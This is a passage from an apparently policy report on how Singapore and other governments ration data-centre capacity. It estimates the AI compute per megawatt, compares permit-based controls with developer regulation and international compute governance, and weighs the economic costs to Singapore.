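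Local opposition has affected far more capacity than formal bans have. It blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about US$130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to the research group Data Center Watch, cited in The Straits Times' *Thailand freezes 49 data centres as resource fears escalate*. The projects are probably in the United States, where the group tracks opposition.

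US$130 billion would pay for around 13 GW at US$10 million per megawatt for the buildings. If the total includes servers and accelerators, which can cost several times as much as the building, the capacity is more like 3 or 4 GW. Either amount is large compared with the 1.6 GW in Singapore. But "blocked or delayed" covers both cancelled campuses and ones that waited two months for a hearing, and a developer refused in one county can apply in the next, so the figure is better evidence of obstacles to building than of lost capacity.

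### Directed siting: China

China has tried to change where data centres are built without capping their number. In February 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission, its planning agency, and three other national bodies launched the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, which designated eight national computing hubs containing ten data centre clusters. Four hubs are in or near the main eastern cities and the Sichuan basin. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, where land and power are cheaper.

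The plan sorts work by how quickly users need a response. Storage, backup and other jobs that can tolerate delay are supposed to go west, while work such as payments stays near customers. New clusters must meet a PUE limit of 1.2 in the four western hubs and 1.25 in the others. The plan has no end date, and it needs few exemptions because it does not forbid data centres outside the hubs.

In December 2023 China's government set a target for the hubs to host more than 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025. That share would not measure the shift westwards, because several of the hubs are in the east. Some operators would also have gone to Inner Mongolia anyway for its cheap wind power and cool air.

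Singapore's advice to companies to pair a base at home with sites in Johor or Batam is a similar division of labour, but Singapore has no authority over Johor, whereas Beijing governs Guizhou. Singapore could not stop Johor when it began rejecting applications, or Malaysia when it raised its electricity charges.

### How these limits compare with Singapore's

| Place | What the authorities withheld | Duration | What they exempted | What followed |
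|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | State land | 2019–2022 | Approved projects | Tenders, then licences for all large sites |
| Ireland | Grid connections | November 2021 to December 2025 | Existing contracts | Terms for new connections, with no cap |
| Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer | Planning consent | July 2019 to July 2020 | Granted and pending permits; efficient projects | Zoned areas, with a cap in Haarlemmermeer |
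| Netherlands | Permission for hyperscale sites outside set areas | Since 2022 | Existing and permitted sites | Still in force |
| Thailand | New electricity and water connections | Since September 2026 | Operating sites; in practice, those under construction | Seven levels of rules and central screening |

Unlike in the other places, the different agencies that grant permissions in Singapore all answer to one national government with no provinces or city councils beneath it. Ireland's regulator is independent of the energy minister, and a planning board and the courts can each hold up a project that the grid could serve. When the Dutch government limited hyperscale data centres, it had to deal with a province that had granted permits, a city that had agreed to sites and a grid company with a queue.

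Thailand's one-stop service is the most direct attempt to copy Singapore's arrangement, though its committee only sets policy and other bodies still issue the licences. Central control makes it easier to refuse projects quietly and to uphold a refusal, but it also leaves fewer people able to object. Ireland's policy has already had more outside scrutiny in a year than Singapore's pause had in three.

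Whether a limit moves data centres elsewhere depends on the alternatives nearby. Johor, next to Singapore, had cheap land and a government that wanted the business. Amsterdam's halt did not cover towns half an hour away, and a developer in Tucson only had to go to the county instead. Ireland is different because Dublin's constraint is regional, so developers can look elsewhere in the country, as the new policy encourages. Thailand was becoming an alternative to Johor when it froze its projects. A freeze of a few months is unlikely to send many of them away, but companies choosing between Thailand and Malaysia now face two governments that are getting stricter.

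None of these governments lifted its limit and went back to the old rules. Singapore is the only one that holds a competition for a fixed number of megawatts. Haarlemmermeer has a quota but no published competition for it, so early applicants with suitable sites have the advantage. Ireland has no quota and accepts any developer that can provide a power station, which limits entry by cost and favours large companies that have money and can wait. Thailand's system will be the closest to Singapore's tender if its screening committee makes developers compete against one another.

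Ireland's approach suits a country with wind, room to build and gas turbines that the grid can use. Singapore could not adopt all of it, because a data centre that brought its own gas plant would relieve the shortage of generating capacity expected after 2030 but worsen the carbon problem.

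## What a limit on megawatts does to AI development

A government that rations megawatts only indirectly limits the accelerators AI companies can use. Its control over AI depends on how much computing a megawatt can support, which rises every year. Each winner of Singapore's second tender received 50 MW of IT load, a convenient amount to convert into computing capacity.

### How many accelerators 50 MW can run

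NVIDIA, the leading maker of accelerators, now sells them in racks of 72 called Vera Rubin NVL72. According to NVIDIA, a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 Rubin accelerators, or one per 2.5 kW, including its share of the surrounding processors and network equipment. At that rate, a 50 MW IT load would support 20,000 accelerators in about 280 racks.

Dividing by the power of a rack gives a lower number. An engineering essay by the blogger manishklach puts a rack's power budget at 187–227 kW:

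50,000 kW ÷ 187 kW = 267 racks, or about 19,000 accelerators

50,000 kW ÷ 227 kW = 220 racks, or about 16,000 accelerators

A real building would hold even fewer accelerators, because other equipment also needs power. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* specification lists 12 management racks for every eight racks of accelerators. NVIDIA's figure is therefore at the top of the plausible range, and NVIDIA probably assumes that racks seldom draw their full power budget. NVIDIA also doesn't say whether its 100 MW includes cooling. If it does, a 50 MW IT load would hold about 25,000 accelerators at a PUE of 1.25, but the rack figures make that unlikely.

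On Sastry and colleagues' figures, the same building would hold a little under 40,000 of NVIDIA's older H100s. A Rubin accelerator does about 4 quadrillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format, roughly four times as many as an H100. The building's 20,000 Rubins would therefore match about 80,000 H100s, giving it about twice the compute for the same power. This is a cautious estimate, because Rubin is faster still relative to the H100 in the less precise formats that newer models can use.

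A 50 MW building full of Rubin chips is enough for a large training run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a proposal to regulate AI through the companies that supply its computing, calculates that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days. The building could finish that run in about 68 days if its chips were kept equally busy. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked by President Trump, required developers to report runs of that size. However, a single customer would have to rent the whole building, and the four companies that won capacity in Singapore usually divide their buildings among many customers.

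### Beside the largest AI sites

The leading AI companies train their models at sites many times larger than 50 MW. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. The table compares the three largest sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) with Singapore's.

| Site | IT load (MW) | Multiple of one 50 MW award |
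|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon, New Carlisle (operating) | 1,037 | 21 |
| Colossus 2 (operating) | 946 | 19 |
| OpenAI Stargate, Abilene (operating) | 824 | 16 |
| Jurong Island park, if full | 700 | 14 |
| All four Singapore awards of 2026 | 200 | 4 |

Epoch AI says about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's capacity could be between about 740 and 1,450 MW. Even the low end exceeds the capacity of the whole park planned for Jurong Island. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, about 40% more than the official capacity of all Singapore's data centres combined.

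Singapore would probably have no site like these even without rationing, because a single one would use too much of its power. At a PUE of 1.2, New Carlisle draws about 1.2 GW from the grid at full load, a seventh of Singapore's peak demand. No version of the tender would have allowed one customer that much.

### Why a fixed limit does not fix compute

Because the licence lets an operator swap in better chips, the compute in a 50 MW building depends on how quickly chips improve. Three published estimates of that speed give quite different results after five years. The slowest, from Epoch AI, has energy efficiency doubling every three years. The middle one comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), while Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite a faster rate of about 60%. At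 40% a year, the sum for a 50 MW building is:

80,000 × 1.4⁵ = 80,000 × 5.4 = about 430,000 H100 equivalents

| Annual gain in efficiency | Compute per megawatt after five years | H100 equivalents in 50 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 26% (doubles every three years) | 3.2 times | 250,000 |
| 40% | 5.4 times | 430,000 |
| 60% | 10.5 times | 840,000 |

The growth of the largest sites provides a check on the middle rate. According to Epoch AI, their record computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3 times a year. Computing capacity per megawatt at the frontier has therefore grown about 43% a year.

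If the largest sites had stopped adding megawatts, their compute would have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year instead of 3.3. A limit on megawatts therefore slows the growth of compute a great deal without stopping it, but only if it applies to the sites that are growing, which Singapore's limit does not.

Older buildings will gain less than the table suggests. A Vera Rubin rack draws around ten times as much power as air cooling can handle, so the owner of an air-cooled hall must install liquid cooling and heavier electrical equipment before buying the new chips. The Jurong Island buildings will have an advantage if their developers design them for liquid cooling from the start.

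Better training methods cut the power needed still further. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. Combined with a 40% yearly gain in hardware efficiency, this cuts the power needed by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year, or about 1,300 over five years. If both trends held, a training run that fills a 50 MW building today would need 38 kW in 2031, a fraction of one rack. These trends date from 2024 and can't be relied on to last that long. But a government that set a megawatt limit to keep some dangerous ability out of reach would have to keep lowering it, soon to the scale of kilowatts.

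Companies with more compute still get better models from the same methods, so a limit on power has a more lasting effect on which companies lead than on what AI can do.

A regulator could instead write the limit in operations per second, as the 2023 executive order did for its reporting requirement, which covered computing clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second over a fast network. Such a threshold accounts for improvements in chips, but unlike a limit in megawatts, whether a site exceeds it depends on which number format the rule counts. By NVIDIA's specifications, 50 MW of Rubins performs 0.8 × 10²⁰ operations a second in the 16-bit format and 3.5 × 10²⁰ in 8-bit formats, so the same building could be below the threshold or well above it.

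### Training and serving

Training builds a model, using thousands of accelerators that exchange results for weeks or months. Serving, or inference, runs the finished model for users. No users are waiting for answers during training, so a developer can do it wherever there is enough power.

Training does not have to happen in one place. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. A 50 MW building in Singapore could in principle join such a run, though it isn't the obvious choice.

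Serving models is more tied to location than training them. Heim and colleagues point out that large cloud companies spread their data centres around the world to give users quick responses and to keep a local failure from taking the service down everywhere. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a round trip from Singapore to California, some 14,000 km away, takes at least 140 milliseconds. A round trip to Johor takes under a millisecond. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's reply will not notice an extra 140 milliseconds, but a live voice assistant or a card payment check has to respond much faster.

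Data rules restrict the choice of data centre more than distance does. A hospital or bank that must keep its records in Singapore can't use a data centre in Johor for them, however fast the cable is.

A small country's limit on megawatts therefore mainly restricts running models for users, mostly where that has to be done locally. It may also leave less capacity for smaller training jobs, such as adapting an existing model to local languages.

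How tight the limit is for residents depends on what they use AI for. Epoch AI says that a chatbot query uses less electricity than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds, or about 2.8 watt-hours for a 1 kW oven. At that rate, 50 MW of servers running at full load could answer about 430 million queries a day, or 70 for every person in Singapore. But NVIDIA says that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can use up to 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) as traditional AI applications. If power use rises in proportion, the same servers could handle fewer than five such requests per person a day, and companies in Singapore will also want to serve the rest of the region. NVIDIA also advertises that its newer hardware can process up to ten times more tokens per megawatt than the previous generation, but that is a projection from a single model, so it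 is better to treat it as a ceiling.

Both training and running AI models can matter for safety. Scher and Thiergart expect that at times substantial risk will come from running existing models, which is harder to control because running a model takes far less hardware than building it. AI agents doing AI research also run on serving capacity. A limit that affects only serving has little to do with AI safety now, but this could change.

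### What a building permit can reveal

Permits already help outsiders find AI sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presents a public database of the largest sites, built from satellite images, public permits and other open sources. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that analysts use whatever permitting documents they can get to work out a site's power and compute. The database mostly covers sites that will reach 100 MW or more, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and Epoch AI says smaller sites are harder to find.

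Singapore's licence requirement begins at 3 MW, enough to power about 1,200 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, so the government will have a list of sites far smaller than those outside analysts can track reliably.

Singapore's 3 MW threshold is much too high for some purposes. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kW, 1/150 of Singapore's threshold. The draft would also prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. On the figures used earlier, a 50 MW building could complete a run of that size in about 16 hours.

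Scher and Thiergart argue that an international agreement should track chips instead of data centres, because a government could hide a cluster of 5,000 accelerators that uses no more power than 5,500 American homes. Accelerators at 20 such sites could then work together, for a total of 100,000. A government regulating domestic companies faces less determined evasion, and they concede that watching data centres may be enough in that case.

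### Stopping construction until AI is safe

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres across the United States until Congress passed laws on AI. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and let communities refuse data centres. The House version went to committee in June, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

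The bill has to define an AI data centre, a problem Malaysia also faces with its preference for AI facilities. It counts any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 MW that can either deliver 20 kW to a single rack or cool its equipment with liquid. The second test is easy to check from drawings. It treats connected sites under common control as one, so a company could not avoid it by splitting its own project into smaller sites. But it would also cover a bank's data centre above 20 MW that used liquid cooling to save electricity, as Singapore's Green Data Centre Roadmap recommends for dense racks.

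The bill doesn't define "upgrading", the word that matters most for compute. If replacing old accelerators with new ones counts as upgrading, the moratorium would freeze compute at existing sites as well as megawatts. Otherwise, those sites could keep getting about 40% more compute per megawatt every year.

*AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), published in the magazine Reason, collects objections to a bill for a national ban on data centres. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that the bill "might as well be called the 'Hand China the Lead on AI Act'". The Democratic senators John Fetterman and Mark Warner also attacked the idea. The article also argues that towns can already refuse data centres and that a national ban would take the choice away from towns that want them. The argument for local choice is weaker than it seems, because a town decides on noise,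 water and tax revenue and has no way to judge what a model might do to people elsewhere.

Federal control would also be new. State commissions have authority over where large users can connect to the grid, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026). Some states are making it harder for towns to reject projects, while New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has imposed a moratorium.

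### Conditions on the companies that supply compute

A permit can also come with duties. Heim and colleagues propose four for compute providers, a term they use for any company that makes large-scale computing available, including an AI developer with its own data centre. Providers would secure AI models against theft, keep records of who uses how much compute, verify what customers say about their work, and cut off those who break the rules. Heim and colleagues compare this with how governments already make airlines check passengers and banks check account holders. They also suggest that governments might license the providers themselves.

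Cloud providers already have much of the necessary information because they bill for it, including how many accelerators a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves in and out. From this they can usually estimate the compute used, and Heim and colleagues think providers could learn to distinguish a large training run from ordinary serving. Very few customers rent enough hardware to train a leading model, so the rules need not affect the rest. Providers can't currently confirm finer details, such as what data a model was trained on, without access to the customer's code and data.

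In a building like those planned for Jurong Island, the duties would fall on different companies. A landlord such as Equinix or Digital Realty controls physical access, power and cooling, while the tenant owns the servers and may rent them out to others.

| Duty | Possible licence condition | Who could meet it in a shared building |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect stored models against theft | Landlord for the premises, tenant for the servers |
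| Record keeping | Report the number and type of accelerators, and customers above a set size | Tenant; the landlord knows only names and power use |
| Verification | Check a declared training run against hardware hours | Tenant |
| Enforcement | Cut off a customer when the regulator orders it | Either, but the landlord would cut off everyone behind that tenant |

Singapore's DC licence applies to the landlord, but most of the conditions in this table should apply to a different company. The major FDI licence also covers large cloud providers, so it would suit these conditions better if the government wanted to impose them. Protecting AI models would fit among that licence's security duties. An inventory of accelerators would be a simple start, since an official can count racks and compare the count with the electricity bill.

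Conditions on data centres need proportionate penalties. AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*, a guide for American campaigners and councils, recommends a special permit that lets local authorities set terms for each data centre. It cites a county in Arkansas as an example to avoid, because the penalty for an operator that breaks the county's data centre ordinance is $1,000.

### Rules for the developer instead

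Most of the American proposals of 2026 would regulate AI developers directly rather than data centres. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Frontier Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their advanced systems.

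Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has gone further than most of the industry. In June 2026 Amodei called for a government power to block or reverse the release of models that pose unacceptable risks, as InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reports. The November essay by Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extends the idea to training. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the five principles in detail:

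- Developers assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government bodies or approved outsiders test and audit the models, and regulators can block release, training or internal use.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
- A developer waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and the regulator can extend the wait.
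- Safety and security standards rise with a model's abilities, and regulators can stop training or deployment that falls short.

None of the five mentions land, power or buildings. Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The June essay also described opposition to data centres as largely an outlet for other economic worries about AI. Anthropic would lose a great deal from a pause or a building ban. That is a reason to test these views, but it does not make them wrong.

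Amodei's approach can affect AI development sooner than data centre licensing can. Equinix will take about three and a half years to open the data centre it won in Singapore's first tender, so refusing a permit today changes the supply of compute around 2030. A regulator that can order a developer to wait 90 days can affect development the same week. Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's main training from November to January without being refused a data centre.

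Compute records could help check whether developers obey orders. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the plan but doubts that risk reports and audits would have "teeth", since a determined company could probably game a report. Records of hardware use come from the compute provider instead of the developer, and they could show whether a training run had stopped. This works less well where the developer owns its data centre or has close financial ties with the provider, as Anthropic has with Amazon. Heim and colleagues warn that both sides then have a motive to misreport, and recommend extra outside checks and protection for whistleblowers.

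Congress may return to these ideas in 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). President Trump has dismissed the calls for regulation and could veto any bill that passes. Some Democrats think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

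### Objections to using permits, and the replies

Permits take no account of what a building computes. Conditions on its tenants partly make up for this, because billing records can distinguish a large training run from other work. Only tests of the resulting model can show whether it is dangerous, so permits can support the rules Amodei proposes but cannot replace them.

A general limit on megawatts restricts every kind of computing, including that of hospitals and banks. Scher and Thiergart, writing in 2024, cite an estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centre power, though the share has grown since. The limit may even restrict AI least, because AI companies have been willing to pay a great deal for capacity. If scarcity raises rents, a hospital may give up its space before an AI company does.

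Officials could exempt ordinary data centres from a limit on megawatts, but they would then have to define an AI data centre, which is difficult. They can also reserve some capacity for essential services when they hold a tender. Singapore's judged tenders could accommodate such a reserve, but the published criteria for either round did not include one. For AI safety, a rule based on the number of accelerators would be fairer than one based on megawatts, because a hospital with no large clusters would have nothing to report.

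The objection that companies can rent capacity abroad is harder to answer. Heim and colleagues expect strict rules in one country to push compute providers and customers towards laxer ones, taking the riskiest projects out of view. Singapore's pause pushed a lot of data centre development abroad for ordinary commercial reasons, and a company trying to avoid safety rules would have one more reason to leave.

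All the possible responses involve other governments. American export rules already restrict who may buy advanced chips and have begun to cover remote use. The Sanders bill would prohibit exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. Heim and colleagues discuss a less strict version, a "club" in which countries get access to the best chips if they supervise their compute providers. They acknowledge that this could damage the American chip industry and that it works only while the members lead in making chips.

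### What share of the world's compute would have to take part?

The last objection, that one country cannot bind the others, is partly a question of quantity. Suppose a group of countries controls large training runs on its territory, and everyone else does not. The group fails if the outsiders can assemble enough compute to do what it forbids. So the share of world capacity that the group needs is:

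1 − (power needed for the forbidden run ÷ power that outsiders could pool if they held everything)

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centres had about 30 GW of power capacity in late 2025, and the largest operating site now has about 1 GW. If outsiders could pool everything they had, a group would need to control about 97% of the total to stop them from matching that site. In practice, the outsiders would be rival companies and governments with other uses for their chips. If they could pool only a third of their capacity, they would need 3 GW to match the site, so the group would need to control 90%.

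The power needed for a given training run falls as training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, a run that needs 1 GW today will need about 330 MW next year and 110 MW the year after.

| Run that the group wants to prevent | Share needed if outsiders pool everything | Share needed if they pool a third |
|---|---|---|
| Today's 1 GW run | 97% | 90% |
| The same result a year later | 99% | 97% |
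| The same result two years later | Over 99% | 99% |

The world total has also grown since 2025, which raises every figure. These rough sums are consistent with what Scher and colleagues concluded by a different method. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American–Chinese halt without other countries would last a couple of years. A group that instead wants only to stay ahead of everyone else needs a much smaller share, because whoever has the most compute gets the most powerful models.

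No group of countries that only host data centres is likely to reach 97%. The countries that make chips could come much closer, because fewer than 20 factories produce the chips that AI needs. That is the best argument for controlling chips before data centres, and most proposals for a worldwide system start with chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for instance, would have chipmakers report production and sales to an international registry, and inspectors would check the reports against customs papers and factory logs. Regional groups, including one in Southeast Asia, could coordinate the inspections.

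A group that needs nearly all the world's compute can fall short by leaving out even a small host. Not all of Singapore's 1.6 GW holds accelerators, but if it did, it would equal about 5% of the 2025 world total, and a group without it could not reach a 97% target. The 4.2 GW that companies have built or planned in Johor would equal 14% of that total, though much of that capacity may never open and the world total will be larger by then.

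Singapore also matters as a transit point for chips and computing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a major NVIDIA customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. An up-to-date list of the accelerators in each licensed building, and who rents them, would help to settle such cases. It would probably do more for AI governance than any change in the number of megawatts Singapore releases, and the government could make it a licence condition without refusing anyone a data centre.

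## Economic costs, benefits and digital sovereignty

Singapore rations data centres because of their power use and carbon emissions. As a result, customers pay more for space and some investment goes to neighbouring countries. When MPs debated the licensing law in October 2026, they also asked whether households would end up paying. A larger question is whether a country that limits its own data centres will control enough computing power when it needs it.

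### Prices and who pays them

Building a data centre in Singapore cost an average of US$14.53 per watt in 2025, second only to Tokyo, according to figures from the consultancy Turner & Townsend cited in Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* (2026). At that price, a 50 MW building costs about US$730 million, excluding servers. The average for 2023–24 was US$11.23 per watt, so costs may have risen by almost 30% in a year or two, if both figures cover the same things. Dense multi-storey buildings would be expensive under any policy, so rationing is not the main cause of the high costs.

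Space is scarce too. Mah reports in *Is Singapore doing enough in the data centre race?* that only 1.65% of Singapore's data centre capacity was vacant in 2023, the lowest rate of any city that Cushman & Wakefield tracked. Low vacancy can come from strong demand as well as restricted supply, so the pause may not be the cause. In Johor, vacancy was even lower in mid-2026, at 0.7%, after capacity there had more than doubled in a year.

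Landlords seldom publish what they charge for large halls, so it is hard to say how much of the rent in Singapore is a premium for scarcity. Building costs give a rough minimum for how much more a landlord must charge there than in Malaysia. In 2023–24 a megawatt cost US$2.7 million more to build in Singapore, so a landlord that needs to earn 10% a year on its investment must charge about US$22 more per kilowatt each month to cover the difference. Land and electricity add to that. Only the part of the rent gap that these costs do not explain would be the effect of rationing.

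Electricity makes up 50–60% of an operator's running costs, according to The Business Times' *Record electricity prices*, and tariffs rose 17% in the third quarter of 2026. Running costs would rise by 8–10% for an operator that bought all its power at the new rate. Most operators had fixed their prices for six to 24 months, so some will not face the increase until 2027.

Landlords will pass most of the electricity cost on to their tenants. Keppel DC Reit, a listed property trust that owns data centres, recovers more than 90% of the electricity cost of its shared buildings in Singapore and Ireland from tenants. Tenants who object have little vacant data centre space to move to in Singapore. Analysts who spoke to the newspaper thought a mass departure highly unlikely, though one expected high power costs to push the next wave of growth across the border.

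### Did scarcity favour incumbents?

Companies that already own data centres in Singapore gain from scarcity because they can charge more for their space and can show a local record when the government releases more capacity. All four winners of the second tender were incumbents, and GDS was the only newcomer to win in the pilot. Mah puts each pilot award at 20 MW, so newcomers received about 20 MW of the 280 MW awarded across both rounds, or 7%.

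That doesn't prove bias, because incumbents may have made up most of the bidders. Suppose 20 companies had applied in the second round and the government had drawn four at random. If 16 of the 20 were incumbents, there would have been a 38% chance that all four winners were incumbents. If only 10 were, the chance would have been 4%. The government could settle the question by publishing how many newcomers applied, without naming them.

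The new law may preserve any advantage because IMDA must weigh each applicant's experience. However, the award to GDS suggests that experience abroad also counts.

### Investment and jobs per megawatt

At the 2023–24 construction price, the 200 to 800 MW of data centre capacity that Singapore's restrictions may have kept out would have cost between US$2.2 billion and US$9 billion over about seven years. The country's GDP in 2025 was about S$747 billion (US$584 billion), based on official figures in AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026). The lost construction would therefore equal 0.05% to 0.2% of GDP a year. Servers would have added several times as much spending, most of it on imports.

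Singaporean companies also own part of the data centre capacity that went to Johor. ST Telemedia Global Data Centres is building a campus there, and Singtel's Nxera has a joint venture with Telekom Malaysia. Singapore loses the construction work on these projects but keeps some of the profit.

Data centres create few jobs once they open. Tan Kiat How conceded this in the October debate, according to Lianhe Zaobao, and argued that their value lies in the banks, hospitals, factories and software companies that use them. Ministers also point to the digital economy, which reached S$144.1 billion in 2025, or 19.3% of GDP. That figure is a poor measure of what data centres contribute, because a software company in Singapore counts towards it even if its servers are in Johor.

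Malaysia's central bank estimates that data centres contributed RM14.1 billion to GDP in 2025, up from RM0.9 billion in 2021, according to Malaysiakini's Chinese edition. They drew an average of 710 MW that year, or 6.2 TWh in total, so each kilowatt-hour produced about RM2.30 (S$0.70) of GDP. Singapore's whole economy produces nearly S$13 of GDP for each kilowatt-hour it uses. The Malaysian figure is lower even though it includes construction, which will shrink when the boom ends.

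Many useful industries add little value per kilowatt-hour, so the comparison is no reason to ban data centres, but it does mean that their direct contribution cannot justify giving them more than a tenth of Singapore's electricity. That share has to be justified by work that needs to be done in Singapore. Tan's examples include banking and AI services that need fast responses, and health and digital identity systems that hold sensitive records.

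### Will the next AI data centres go elsewhere?

All 19 MPs who spoke in the debate supported the Bill. CNA reports that Sharael Taha, from the governing party, warned against limiting growth until "the next generation of AI infrastructure simply goes elsewhere". Saktiandi Supaat asked whether the new rules would drive investment to regional rivals. Tan replied that Singapore has never competed on cheap land or electricity and does not need to host every megawatt. Tan cited the more than 20 applications in the second tender as a sign that operators still want to be there.

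The number of applications is weak evidence. If 20 bidders each wanted 50 MW, they asked for five times the 200 MW on offer, but almost any well-connected city that released that much capacity after years of scarcity would attract many bidders. The count also leaves out companies that had already given up on Singapore.

Taha's warning has partly come true, since some of the demand that Singapore turned away went to Johor. The largest AI sites would have been too big for Singapore's grid under any policy, so the country's realistic loss is in mid-sized sites that run models for users in the region. Those sites could have been built in Singapore or elsewhere.

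Taha also asked what compliance would cost per megawatt. Lower power bills would offset part of the cost of meeting the PUE rules. An older data centre with 10 MW of IT capacity, running at half load, would save about 8,800 megawatt-hours a year by cutting its PUE from 1.5 to 1.3. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about S$1.75 million a year, so an upgrade costing up to S$1.75 million per megawatt of IT capacity would pay for itself within ten years.

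Data centre owners pay for new chillers, but tenants who cover the electricity bill get most of the savings. Owners therefore had little reason to upgrade voluntarily, which is a good argument for a compulsory standard. For the same reason, grants for cooling equipment would partly subsidise tenants, many of them large foreign companies.

### Do data centres raise household bills?

When Louis Chua asked about electricity prices, Tan said that data centres do not push up household bills, because they buy power at commercial prices and pay for their own grid connections. But Tan accepted that all users share the cost when the grid as a whole needs reinforcing.

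Households and data centres have separate electricity contracts but draw on the same power stations. Extra demand raises prices for everyone if it forces more expensive plants to run. This effect should be small at present because Singapore has plenty of spare capacity and most of its plants burn the same fuel. It could become large after 2030 if demand catches up with supply.

The price of gas, Singapore's main fuel for power, is a much more likely cause of the 17% jump in electricity tariffs than data centres, whose consumption grew too slowly to explain it. It rose by about 0.8 TWh a year between 2020 and 2024, which added only about 0.3% to national demand each quarter.

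Grid costs are a better complaint. Between 2019 and 2024, data centres' consumption grew by about 3.75 TWh and the whole country's by about 6 TWh. Data centres therefore accounted for around 60% of the growth, though rounding in the official figures could put the true share anywhere from half to three-quarters. The sum below assumes that they cause 60% of the S$5.3 billion that Singapore may spend on its grid by 2029, and pay for 11%, their share of consumption:

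S$5.3 billion × (0.60 − 0.11) = S$2.6 billion

This comes to about 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour when spread over 30 years and across everyone else's consumption. A household that uses 400 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about S$8 a year, or perhaps twice that with interest. This is probably an overestimate, because grid spending also covers ageing cables, imported power and electric vehicles.

The sum is small, but it is fair to ask why households should pay it. He Ting Ru, an opposition MP, said consumers should not bear the cost of such upgrades. Malaysia already makes data centres pay for them. Singapore could do the same, and operators that have waited years to get in would be unlikely to leave over the charge.

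Dennis Tan, also of the opposition, had raised a different worry in February 2026, that data centres might outbid households and small firms for electricity, particularly while low-carbon power is scarce (The Online Citizen, *Dennis Tan calls for sustainable AI growth and a just green transition*, 2026). The worry has some basis for green power, since the winners of the second tender alone could take more than 40% of the biomethane pilot. Large buyers also get better terms. The landlord CapitaLand Ascendas Reit has fixed its electricity rates in Singapore until June 2027 and, by buying in bulk, secured a favourable pricing formula after that.

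### "Maximum value from compute"

Tan told parliament that the government's ambition was "maximum value from compute" rather than maximum compute. This fits Singapore's AI strategy. In *Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How at Launch of Singtel Digital InfraCo*, Tan (2026) repeats Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's line that the country's advantage lies in deploying AI rather than building the largest models. One centre run by a local university and NVIDIA has helped 70 companies deploy 50 AI tools, including an automated eye test for hospital patients. Such tools need very little computing capacity compared with AI training.

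If local use is the goal, the obvious measure of value is how much of the capacity serves people and companies in Singapore. The government publishes no such figure, so outsiders cannot yet check whether the tenders achieve the sensible aim of "maximum value". The published criteria for the two tenders also set no minimum for local use, so a winner can satisfy the economic test with investment, training or research partnerships and then rent every hall to customers abroad.

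Political pressure to show results is growing. On 6 November, days after American voters backed candidates and measures widely seen as hostile to data centres, Tan called the sector "politically salient", according to *Data centre sector ‘politically salient’; Singapore takes practical approach to regulation* in The Business Times. Tan said communities were asking what they receive in return for their water, land and grid capacity.

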